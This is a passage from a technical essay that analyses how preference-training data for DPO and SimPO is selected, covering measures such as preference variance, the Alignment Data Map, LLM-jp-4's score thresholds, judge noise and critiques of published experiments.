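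$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

The average probability is exactly one half, because the sum includes each pair in both orders and the two probabilities add up to 1. PVar is 0 when all the rewards are equal and reaches its maximum, 0.25, only when every pair has a near-certain winner. In theory the rewards are the implicit rewards of the model in training, but those change with each update, so Guo and colleagues use a fixed reward model from the Skywork series instead. They sample five responses per prompt from the model they are about to train, which gives ten distinct pairs.

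Two prompts with the same average show how PVar departs from the other measures:

| Rewards | Average | Largest gap | Variance | PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 20 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 0.10 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.20 |

The first prompt has the larger gap and eight times the variance, but only half the PVar, because PVar roughly measures the share of pairs with a clear winner. Six of the first prompt's ten pairs are ties, which contribute nothing, and the other four contribute 0.25 each, for an average of 0.10. In the second prompt every pair has a likely winner, and the contributions run from 0.145 for a gap of 2 to nearly 0.25 for a gap of 8. A gap of 5 already contributes 0.243, so widening it further barely changes PVar.

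That share may not be what a developer needs. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues train on one pair per prompt, the highest-reward response against the lowest, so they leave out nine of the ten pairs behind each PVar value. The first prompt would supply a pair with a gap of 20, and the ties among its four bad responses would make no difference.

Guo and colleagues justify PVar partly by saying that responses with high but very similar rewards could have high reward variance. This is a mistake, because similar rewards have low variance whether they are high or low. Unlike variance, PVar levels off when the gaps between rewards are large, which limits the influence of a single extreme reward. When all the gaps are small, PVar is approximately $nv/(8(n-1))$ for $n$ responses with reward variance $v$, so it ranks prompts with the same number of responses in nearly the same order as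 variance does.

Because of this leveling off, PVar depends on the scale of the scores. If every reward in the table is divided by 10, the first prompt's PVar becomes 0.058 and the second's 0.012, which reverses their order. Rescaling never changes how prompts rank by gap or variance. PVar therefore suits reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, because the differences between their scores are supposed to be log-odds of winning. Differences between judge grades or cosine similarities have no such meaning. Anyone who computes PVar from those scores has to choose a scale first, and that choice can change which prompts are kept.

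### Drawing the Alignment Data Map

The Alignment Data Map uses the average and the variance together. Lee and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. Calculate the average and variance of the scores for each prompt.
2. Sort the prompts by variance and put the top third in the high-variance group.
3. Sort the remaining two-thirds by average. The upper half is the high-average group and the lower half is the low-average group.

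They applied this to 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts, so each group has about 6,500. With their similarity scores, the cutoff for the high-variance group was 0.018, and the cutoff between the other two groups was an average of 0.81. Their formula for spread includes a square root, so it gives a standard deviation, although they call it variance. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it changes what the 0.018 cutoff means. If 0.018 is a standard deviation, then two-thirds of the prompts had four responses almost equally similar to GPT-4o's answer, which is hard to believe because four different models wrote them. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.13, which is more plausible.

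Six invented prompts, each with four grades on a 1-to-10 scale, show the procedure at work. The PVar column treats the grades as rewards.

| Prompt | Scores | Average | Variance | Largest gap | PVar | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 8.75 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.03 | High-average |
| B | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.03 | Low-average |
| C | 9, 8, 2, 3 | 5.50 | 9.25 | 7 | 0.18 | High-variance |
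| D | 10, 9, 9, 4 | 8.00 | 5.50 | 6 | 0.14 | High-variance |
| E | 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.04 | High-average |
| F | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.04 | Low-average |

C and D have the highest variances, so they form the high-variance group. Of the other four, A and E have higher averages than B and F. In this example, choosing by the largest gap or by PVar would also have selected C and D.

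The order of the steps matters. D has the second-highest average of the six, but the first cut removes it before it can be compared with E for the high-average group. Keeping the third with the highest averages, regardless of variance, would select A and D, while keeping the third with the lowest variance, regardless of average, would select A and B. Lee and colleagues tried both simpler rules as baselines. A is the only example that all three methods would select.

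The groups are also relative to the dataset. A third of the prompts would be "low-average" even if every response in the dataset were excellent, and a third would be "high-variance" even if every prompt had responses of nearly equal quality. A group's name is therefore a poor guide to how good its responses are or how far apart their scores are, and results for one dataset's high-average group may not apply to another's.

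A prompt's group doesn't determine the score gap in its training pair either. When the rejected response is chosen at random, as is usual with UltraFeedback, D yields a pair scored 10 and 9 two times out of three, a gap as small as any in the high-average group. To control the gap, a developer has to choose the pair as well as the prompt.

### Fixed thresholds in LLM-jp-4

Many developers use fixed cutoffs instead of relative groups. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe training two open Japanese models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and document their selection rule in unusual detail. For ordinary prompts, they keep an example only if its best response scores above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points higher than its worst.

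Of the six prompts above, this rule keeps only C and D. B and F fail both of its requirements. A and E have good enough best responses, but their gaps are only 1. Keeping the high-average group would select A and E instead, so the two rules have no selected prompts in common.

The two rules do not always conflict so sharply. A prompt with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 7 passes the LLM-jp-4 rule, but its variance is only 0.75. In a dataset where more than a third of the prompts had a higher variance, it would also be in the high-average group. Both rules also reject prompts like B, where every response is poor. However, the LLM-jp-4 rule does not directly limit the average, and C passes with an average of 5.5.

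Liu and colleagues drew most of their prompts at random from the data they had used for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They also added one source of safety prompts. The fine-tuned model then generated four responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, and the open model gpt-oss-120b graded them.

The judge graded responses using two prompts, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness grades ran from 1 to 10 and were based on usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. Safety grades ran from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 mark safety violations, 3 marks a response that is safe but not useful or has major problems unrelated to safety, and 4 and 5 mark safe, acceptable answers. With both prompts, the judge wrote a brief justification before the grade. It was instructed to grade mainly the final answer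 and not to penalize short reasoning, because the models can reason at low, medium or high effort.

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Best score must be | above 6 | above 3 |
| Largest gap must be | at least 2 | at least 1 |

The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. When several responses tied for the lowest score, Liu and colleagues picked up to two at random, so one prompt could supply two pairs. They dropped any pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, to limit bias towards length. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. They ran DPO for two passes over the pairs with $\beta = 0.5$. This value holds the model closer to its starting point than the 0.1 in Guo and colleagues' main experiments or the 0.01 that Lee and colleagues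 used for DPO.

The safety thresholds allow pairs in which neither response contains a safety violation. For example, a response graded 5 and another graded 4 satisfy both conditions. Training on that pair teaches the model to avoid minor flaws, not unsafe answers. A developer would have to require a rejected score of 2 or below to ensure that each pair contrasts a safe response with an unsafe one.

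Liu and colleagues evaluate the finished models but do not compare these thresholds with others or with DPO on unfiltered pairs. Their work therefore documents a development team's choice of recipe without showing that the choice helped.

With a fixed threshold, the number of pairs kept depends on the data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) kept 148,764 pairs with a minimum score gap of 1 but only 1,815 with a minimum of 5, so any comparison of the two settings also reflects an 82-fold difference in training set size. The higher minimum also increased the share of pairs whose better response came from a stronger teacher model.

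The yield can also fall as the model in training improves. From a set of Japanese math problems, the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model produced 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. This is probably because all four answers are correct more often with more reasoning, which leaves no gap between them. The length limits may also account for part of the drop, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many pairs each filter removed.

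### Why high averages come with low spread

On a scale with a top and a bottom, the average limits the variance. If every score lies between $L$ and $U$, then $(U - s_i)(s_i - L)$ is never negative, and averaging it over the responses gives

$$v \le (U - \bar s)(\bar s - L)$$

Prompts with very high or very low average scores cannot have high variance. On a 1-to-10 scale, the maximum variance is 20.25 at an average of 5.5, 14 at an average of 8, 8 at an average of 9, and 0.89 at an average of 9.9. It falls in the same way toward the bottom of the scale. The high-variance group therefore tends to contain prompts with averages between these extremes.

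A developer who keeps only the examples with the highest average scores also ends up with low spread. Training results from that subset alone cannot show whether the high averages or the low spread mattered.

Lee and colleagues defined their three groups by similarity scores, then plotted them again using GPT-4's 1-to-5 grades. Most prompts in the high-average group had an average grade of about 4.5 or more and a variance near zero. Grades that average 4.5 on this scale can have a variance as high as 1.75, so the scale alone does not explain variances that low. The grouping by similarity evidently also holds, at least roughly, for GPT-4's grades.

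A maximum score can also hide real differences between responses. If a judge gives four responses a 5 out of 5, they may be equally good, or they may differ in quality above the level that earns a 5. A reward model's scores have no fixed maximum and can still differ for such responses, so a map based on them may put the same prompt in a different group.

Expected grades reduce ties, but they still have a ceiling. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, a judge graded each response on four aspects. For each aspect, the developers took the expected grade over the digits 1 to 5, so no score could exceed 5, and then they averaged the four scores. Across more than 6.2 million responses, correlations between the aspects ranged from 0.838 to 0.916. The aspects therefore measured nearly the same thing, and averaging them added less information than averaging four independent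 judgments would.

### What scorer noise does to the groups

Scores vary even when the response does not. Suppose each observed score is $s_i = t_i + e_i$, where $t_i$ is the score the response would get on average over many attempts and the errors $e_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The errors add $\tau^2$ to the expected average of the squared scores and $\tau^2/n$ to the expected square of the average score. The variance is the first quantity minus the second, so

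$$\mathbb{E}[v] = v_t + \tau^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

where $v_t$ is the variance of the error-free scores. Noise thus makes every prompt look more spread out than it is.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides a realistic value for $\tau$. Two small OpenAI models each scored the same responses 50 times on a 1-to-10 scale, and the repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With four candidates, noise of that size adds 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27 to the expected variance. Prompts A, B, E and F have variances of 0.19 or 0.25, below the 0.27 that four identical responses would show on average, so their scores give no evidence that any response to the same prompt is better than another. The variances for C and D, 9.25 and 5.5, are far above 0.27. The standard deviation may be higher than 0.6 for mid-quality responses, because the responses in the study averaged above 9 and the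 scale's maximum of 10 left little room for upward errors.

Noise raises the expected variance of some prompts more than others, because judges are much less consistent on some prompts. When Yagubyan had the judges compare pairs repeatedly, the share of verdicts that went against the majority was 6% or less for half of the questions but above 20% for more than a quarter. Prompts that a judge scores erratically will tend to end up in the high-variance group, even if their responses are equally good. Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. Four rounds would cut the 0.27 to about 0.07.

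Rules based on the largest gap are more sensitive to noise, particularly when there are many candidates. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, with normally distributed errors and $\tau = 0.6$. The highest and lowest scores will differ by at least 2 points about 9% of the time with four candidates and about 44% of the time with twelve. A threshold that works reasonably well for LLM-jp-4's four candidates would therefore accept many pairs that differ only by noise if a developer kept it and sampled more responses.

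Noise also makes high scores partly a matter of luck. If a prompt's four responses all deserve a 7 and $\tau = 0.6$, the highest of the four scores will average about 7.6 and the lowest about 6.4. A developer who pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses will see an average gap of about 1.2, although the responses are equally good and the label is arbitrary. If the judge scored the two responses again, both would average 7. The same happens to prompts that a developer selects for high averages, but less strongly, because the error in an average of four scores has a standard deviation of only 0.3.

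*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) found this instability in practice. In three rounds, a judge scored the same eight attempts at transcribing each of 39 tables. All three scores matched for 69% of the attempts, but the same attempt or attempts had the top score in every round for only 41% of the tables. The top choice depends on all eight scores, so it is less repeatable than any one of them. The attempts came from a loop that revised its own output, so many were probably close in quality, as responses from a single model often are.

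### Errors that repeated scoring cannot remove

The noise formula covers only errors that vary independently between responses. Other errors affect the groups differently, depending on what the responses have in common.

If a judge is harsh on a whole topic, every response to a prompt on that topic loses the same amount, so the average falls by that amount and the spread stays the same. Adding more responses doesn't correct this. The error can move prompts between the high-average and low-average groups, but it can move a prompt across the variance cutoff only by changing how close its scores are to the end of the scale. A bias towards Markdown does affect the spread, because only some responses use Markdown. Repeated scoring corrects neither error.

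*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that sampling temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeated scores, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature therefore removes much of the noise without extra computation, but each judge's overall severity barely changed with temperature. Apertus 1.5's judge runs at temperature 0, which makes its scores repeatable but not more accurate.

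Repeated scoring with the same instructions also cannot show how much the scores depend on the wording of those instructions, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out. Yagubyan rewrote a comparison prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Before trusting a map, a developer could score a few hundred prompts with two versions of the instructions and count how many prompts change groups.

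### How many candidates are enough

If the scored responses are the same ones that will form the training pairs, as in LLM-jp-4, two scores are enough to describe the available pair, apart from scoring errors. The number of scored responses matters more when the scores are used to estimate how a model's future responses will score, or whether a prompt generally produces mixed results, because the average and variance are then estimates from a small sample.

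The table shows how precise those estimates are when a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution. The second and fourth columns are in units of that distribution's standard deviation.

| Candidates | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the variance, relative to its expected value | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 141% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 82% | 2.06 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 71% | 2.33 |
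| 8 | 0.35 | 53% | 2.85 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 43% | 3.26 |

Spread is much harder to estimate than the average. With four candidates, the observed variance is less than 40% of its expected value about a quarter of the time, so a prompt with mixed results can easily end up in one of the low-spread groups. Four or five candidates are probably enough to separate prompts as different as A and C, but they are too few to reliably find the top tenth of a dataset by spread, since many of the prompts selected will be there because of an unusual draw.

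Another problem with the largest gap is that it grows with the number of candidates, even when the quality of the responses stays the same. Doubling the candidates from four to eight raises the expected gap by 38%. A minimum gap of 2 is therefore easier to meet with the 8 or 12 candidates that Apertus 1.5 uses in one training stage than with the four that LLM-jp-4 uses. Variance is easier to compare, especially with $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the denominator, which removes its slight dependence on the number of candidates.

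The source of the candidates matters as well as their number. LLM-jp-4's four responses come from one model, so their spread reflects how consistently that model answers the prompt. UltraFeedback's four come from randomly drawn models of very different strength. A prompt with scores like D's (10, 9, 9 and 4) may have been given three strong models and one weak one, and a different draw could have put it in the high-average group. Scoring the same four responses more carefully would not reveal this, so a developer would need responses from more of the models, or from the one model that the data will train.

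## Keeping prompts whose responses all score well

Lee and colleagues trained models on each of the Alignment Data Map's three groups. The high-average group, where a prompt's responses all score well and close together, gave the best results. They conclude that a third of the data, chosen this way, can train a model about as well as the full dataset, or better. They first reported these results in May 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

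This result is surprising because DPO and SimPO learn from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response, and pairs from this group usually have little contrast.

### The argument for close, good responses

Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so the chosen response should be worth imitating. That is more likely when all the responses to a prompt are good. A model that already follows instructions avoids many obvious mistakes, so it may learn little from comparing a good answer with a terrible one.

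Lee and colleagues add a technical argument based on the gradient of SimPO:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

$$u = \tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma$$

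Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $u$ is the chosen response's SimPO reward minus the rejected response's reward and the target margin $\gamma$. As in DPO, pairs with close rewards have more influence on training than pairs where the chosen response's reward is much higher, because the factor $\sigma(-u)$ grows as $u$ falls. With the settings used for Llama, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the factor is 0.69 when the average log-probabilities are −0.8 for the chosen response and −0.9 for the rejected one. It is 0.27 when they are −0.5 and −1.5.

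The other half of the argument is that the log-probability gradients inside the large brackets tend to be larger when the probability is low, so unlikely responses can cause large, unstable updates. The training curves fit this account. At the start of SimPO training, both chosen and rejected responses had higher log-probabilities in the high-average group than in the low-average group, and the early gradients were smaller and steadier.

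This argument has several weaknesses. As with DPO, similar scores from an outside scorer do not guarantee similar rewards under the model. The training curves compare two groups that both have low spread, so they are evidence only for preferring high averages. The argument also treats large gradients as useful when they come from close pairs but harmful when they come from improbable responses, so it could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

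Low probability also has a limited effect on the gradient. For one token with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logits, the model's output scores, has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$. This length is at least 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and at least 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1, but it never exceeds 1.42. The gradient for a one-in-a-million token is therefore not much larger than for a one-in-ten token. Improbable responses can plausibly make training less steady, but their low probability alone cannot produce unlimited gradients.

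### The main experiments

Lee and colleagues started with supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models. They divided 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts into three groups by similarity to GPT-4o's answers, then trained each model on each group with both DPO and SimPO. For comparison, they also trained on a random third and on all 19,579 prompts. That "full" dataset is only about 31% of UltraFeedback, so each group is about a tenth of UltraFeedback.

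Training ran for three passes through the data. The tests were MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Evol-Instruct, a benchmark whose instructions a language model wrote at varying levels of complexity. These are the AlpacaEval win rates for Llama:

| Training set | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-average third | 25.24% | 17.73% |
| Random third | 4.90% | 13.47% |
| All 19,579 prompts | 17.54% | 18.19% |

With DPO, the high-average group roughly matched the full data, with win rates 0.46 points apart. That difference is much smaller than the standard error of a win rate near 18% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, which is about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. The group beat a random third of the data by 4.3 points, more than twice the standard error of that difference. Matching the full dataset with a third of the labels would be useful to a developer who pays for every label.

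The lead with SimPO is much larger, at 7.7 points over the full data and 20 over a random third of it, but this result depends on a random baseline that seems to have failed.

The SimPO result depended heavily on the scorer. The high-average group reached 27.59% with reward model scores, 25.24% with reference similarity (the figure in the table), and 16.28% with judge grades, which is slightly below the full-data result. So the rule did not reliably beat full-data training, even with the same model and training method.

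The weaker result for judge grades may arise because UltraFeedback's training labels also come from GPT-4's grades. If prompts are chosen because their responses have nearly equal grades, those grades give little basis for labeling one response as better. A reward model may score two responses similarly even though GPT-4 graded them differently, in which case the label is still informative. Relabeling the judge-selected group with the reward model would test this explanation.

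One case study illustrates how the trained models differed, though a single prompt can't establish a general difference. The prompt asked for grammar corrections to a muddled paragraph about a lost purse. The model trained on the high-average group rewrote the whole paragraph and scored 9 out of 10. The models trained on the other two groups discussed which question the speaker was answering, corrected only parts of the text, and each scored 4.

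### Results on other data

Lee and colleagues also tried the map on VLFeedback, a preference dataset of questions about images, with reference answers written by GPT-4V. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images and text, using DPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They tested it on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMBench and the university-level MMMU.

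| Training set | MMBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 41.1 |
| Random third | 71.9% | 42.0 |
| Low-average third | 72.3% | 42.2 |
| High-variance third | 72.0% | 42.1 |
| High-average third | 72.7% | 42.6 |
| Full data | 71.6% | 42.8 |

The high-average group did best of the three, but by very little. MMBench has about 3,000 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, as large as the high-average group's lead over the random third. Preference training hardly changed the model, and on MMBench the full data made it slightly worse. This test therefore adds little support for the rule.

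The researchers ran another experiment on Preference-Dissection, the Chatbot Arena pairs used earlier to check reference scores against human choices. They trained one Llama model on the human choices and another on the choices implied by the scores, using only pairs where the two disagreed. The table shows each model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Training labels | MT-Bench | Evol-Instruct |
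|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.8% | 23.4% |
| Human choices | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Reference scores | 31.9% | 25.7% |

Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that reference scores are reliable even where people disagree with them. But GPT-4o both wrote the references and judged the trained models, so a model that learned to sound like GPT-4o may have been rated higher just for that. The gain is also small. On MT-Bench, 3.8 points amounts to about six verdicts if the judge compared both turns of all 80 conversations. When GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10 instead, both trained models scored below the untrained model's 4.61 on MT-Bench, with 4.50 for human labels and 4.56 for score labels.

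### Did the SimPO baselines learn anything?

The 4.90% win rate for a random third under SimPO is suspiciously low. Meng and colleagues trained the same kind of Llama model on the complete UltraFeedback dataset. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.6% before preference training, 15.5% after DPO and 20.3% after SimPO. The two teams used different judges, so small differences between their figures aren't meaningful. Still, SimPO training on a random third of the data seems to have barely improved Lee and colleagues' model.

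Random subsets don't usually do so badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on a random 30% of a dataset built from UltraFeedback. The model reached a raw win rate of 14.72%, against 15.18% when trained on the whole dataset. A random third also worked reasonably well in the DPO runs with the map, at 13.47%. The SimPO baseline is the exception, more likely because the run failed or was undertrained than because the data was bad.

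In an ablation that points the same way, SimPO training on the third of prompts with the highest average scores, chosen without regard to spread, gave a win rate of 4.82%. This is weaker evidence that low spread is essential than it first appears, because the training set in that run probably shared most of its prompts with the high-average group.

The two sets overlap because of how the map divides the data. Let $N$ be the number of prompts. Take the $N/3$ prompts with the highest averages, and let $h$ be the number of these that are high-variance. The other $N/3 - h$ have the highest averages of all low-variance prompts, so they are also in the map's high-average group. If average and variance were unrelated, $h$ would be $N/9$, and the two sets would share two-thirds of their prompts. High averages tend to come with low variance, so the real overlap is probably larger.

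Replacing at most about 2,200 of the 6,500 prompts therefore seems to have cut the win rate from 25.24% to 4.82%. High-variance prompts would have to be extremely harmful to cause this, yet they made up a third of the full dataset, which reached 17.54%. The full-data run had three times as many training steps, so it might have had time to recover from a slow start when the smaller runs did not. In either case, the ablation does not show that low spread improves training data.

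Repeated runs would show how much of the difference came from chance in training. Lee and colleagues report results over three random seeds and describe them as SimPO runs, but the values match their DPO results. The SimPO gain therefore appears to have been measured from one run per training set.

The Mistral results have a similar problem, because the baselines scored only 5.32% and 6.81% on AlpacaEval. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, a Mistral model of the same kind scored 6.2% before preference training, 12.5% after DPO and 20.8% after SimPO. The baselines may therefore have learned almost nothing from preference training, which would make them easy for a model trained on a selected subset to beat.

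### How the tests favored the method

Lee and colleagues trained for three passes and reported each model's best performance during training. If they chose the best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, every reported score is a little too high. The best of three equally good checkpoints would look about one point better than it was if their errors were independent and each had a standard error of 1.4 points. Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides whether a model got worse later in training. A developer has to choose a checkpoint before seeing its final test results, so choosing checkpoints on a separate validation set would give a fairer comparison.

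GPT-4o's double role also affects the main experiments, where the same version wrote the reference answers and judged MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct. A high average similarity means that the responses to a prompt resemble GPT-4o's answer, so training on them may teach a model to write in a way that GPT-4o rates highly. The best evidence that this doesn't explain the whole effect is the reward-model version, which chose prompts without GPT-4o's answers and still had the highest AlpacaEval win rate. But its lead came from the same SimPO setup as the baselines that appear to have failed.

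The claim about saving human labels is also untested. The proposed method selects prompts first and then pays people to label them, but the experiments used UltraFeedback's existing labels from GPT-4. People labeling the high-average group would be choosing between two good, similar answers, so they would probably disagree more often than on typical pairs. If a developer needed three annotators per pair to get a reliable label, labeling a third of the prompts would take as many labels as labeling every prompt once.

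The DPO comparison on Llama is the most credible part of this evidence. Training on the random sample clearly improved the model, training on the high-average group improved it more, and training on the full data did about as well as the high-average group. The result suggests that a developer who can label only a third of a dataset like UltraFeedback may do better with the high-average group than with a random sample. It does not suggest a large gain over training on the full dataset.

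### A similar rule for user prompts

No other team appears to have replicated the map's training results as of December 2026. Zhang and colleagues include a filtering baseline based partly on a paper they cite as "Lee et al., 2025," but that paper is by a different Lee and describes a different method. Zhang and colleagues' best subset beat full-data training, with a raw win rate of 21.00%. A rule that favors large, consistent score gaps selected that subset, so this result does not show that responses with close scores are better.

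The closest independent success is Meta's Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *R.I.P*. RIP keeps a prompt only if its rejected response is fairly long and has a high reward, and the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards is small. They reasoned that an unclear prompt tends to produce poor responses that vary widely, because the model has to guess what the user wants.

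A stricter way to require uniformly good responses is to keep a prompt only if its worst response scores at least $\tau$ and its best scores at most $g$ more. Every score then lies between $\tau$ and $\tau + g$, so the average is at least $\tau$ and the variance is at most $g^2/4$. One bad response is enough to exclude a prompt, even if the others are excellent.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a training pair for DPO. Yu and colleagues tried several cutoffs for each measure, and the best version kept prompts on the favorable side of the median for all three. The table shows the effect of filtering, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

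| Model and prompts | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, all to filtered | Arena-Hard, all to filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, WildChat | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4% to 57.8% | 37.9 to 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, WildChat | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3% to 67.7% | 70.5 to 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2% to 34.6% | 26.8 to 35.0 |

These baselines are much stronger than the SimPO ones. Preference training on unfiltered WildChat data had already more than doubled the 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 20.9%. The 70B experiment reused the 8B experiment's cutoffs, so the gain probably didn't come from tuning them to one model. People rated the responses in HelpSteer2, so the rule also works with human ratings.

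Training on fewer prompts does not explain the improvement either. Yu and colleagues compared RIP with unfiltered WildChat data at several dataset sizes, and RIP did better at every size. They also had Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct judge whether prompts were useful without seeing any responses. It kept 4,299 prompts, close to RIP's 4,538, but training on them yielded only 45.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

Longer answers seem to account for part of the improvement in raw win rates. For the 70B model, the raw win rate rose 21.6 points and the length-controlled rate rose 13.4. The rule selects partly for long rejected responses, so the length-controlled rate is the safer measure of its benefit.

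Much of the gain may have come from removing bad prompts. WildChat contains nonsense, incomplete questions, and fragments of stories and code. GPT-4 Turbo rated 31.6% of the 20,000 prompts as low-quality. Filtering by the rejected response's reward reduced that share to 7.9%, filtering by its length reduced it to 14.5%, and requiring a small reward gap reduced it only to 26.5%. Applying all three filters together reduced it to zero.

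The gap filter also removed some prompts that were not obviously bad. Yu and colleagues found that many of these were about coding, software and other technical subjects, where responses can vary because a question leaves out details. A developer training a coding assistant should check what the filter removes before using it. UltraFeedback's prompts come from established datasets and probably include less nonsense than WildChat's, so the filter may improve UltraFeedback less.

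### Good responses or close ones?

The high-average group combines two requirements, and the main results from Lee and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues don't show how much each requirement contributes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing them separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tulu 3 project on UltraFeedback prompts, and scored the responses with a Skywork reward model.

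One experiment first kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response across four levels of quality. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 36.5% with the worst rejected responses and 33.6% with the best. The experiment then kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. The win rate rose from 25.8% with low-quality chosen responses to 36.5% with the best. The quality of the chosen response therefore mattered much more than that of the rejected one, and better rejected responses if anything lowered the win rate slightly.

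Pan and colleagues also built six datasets that differ in the chosen response's score and the score gap. The pair averages in the table can be calculated from those two numbers. All the scores are negative on this reward model's scale, and higher is better.

| Chosen score | Score gap | Pair average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | −4.75 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | −3.94 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | −5.82 | 29.2% |
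| −3.56 | 1.34 | −4.23 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | −6.88 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | −7.34 | 21.3% |

When the gaps were similar, chosen responses with higher scores raised the win rate by 8.7 points in the large-gap datasets and 7.1 points in the small-gap ones. When the chosen scores were identical, a larger gap raised it by 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Each win rate is an average over three training runs, but differences of about one point could still be due to chance.

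Pan and colleagues also report a larger benefit from wider gaps, of 3.0 to 4.6 points, in comparisons they describe as holding chosen quality constant. But the chosen scores differ by 0.58 in one comparison and 1.44 in the other, so part of that benefit comes from better chosen responses. The comparisons with identical chosen scores are more reliable.

A pair's average score predicts the results less well than the score of its chosen response. The dataset with the best win rate has the third-highest average, because its rejected responses are poor. High averages may therefore help mainly because they tend to come with good chosen responses. These experiments provide no evidence that low spread also helps.

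The mathematics of DPO shows how training could still work when the two responses are close. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, Pan and colleagues show that the model with the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When the two distributions are identical, the ratio is always 1 and the model learns nothing. But a small difference can matter if $\beta$ is small. Lee and colleagues used a value of 0.01 for DPO, which makes the exponent 100. A response that is 5% more common among chosen than rejected responses would then have its probability multiplied by about 130, before rescaling. Real training stops long before reaching this solution, so the formula shows that close pairs can carry a signal, but not that they carry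 more signal than other pairs.

Pan and colleagues vary which responses form a pair, while the map selects whole prompts, so their experiments do not directly test the high-average group. The results do suggest that the rule discards useful data when it drops a prompt with scores of 10, 9, 9 and 4 for its high spread. A developer could pair the 10 with either 9 to get a close, high-quality pair, or with the 4 and, on this evidence, lose nothing.

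## Keeping prompts whose responses score far apart

The opposite rule favors examples in which one response scores well above another. Guo and colleagues apply it to whole prompts and keep those with high preference variance (PVar), the variance of the predicted probability that one response beats another. Other researchers, including Liu and colleagues in LLM-jp-4, keep individual response pairs with a large score gap.

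If a pair is already labeled, its gap is positive when the chosen response scores higher and negative when the rejected one does. Keeping the pairs with the largest positive gaps therefore also removes pairs whose labels disagree with the scores. PVar cannot do this because it doesn't use the labels.

Supporters of the rule make two main arguments, one about wrong labels and the other about the size of training updates.

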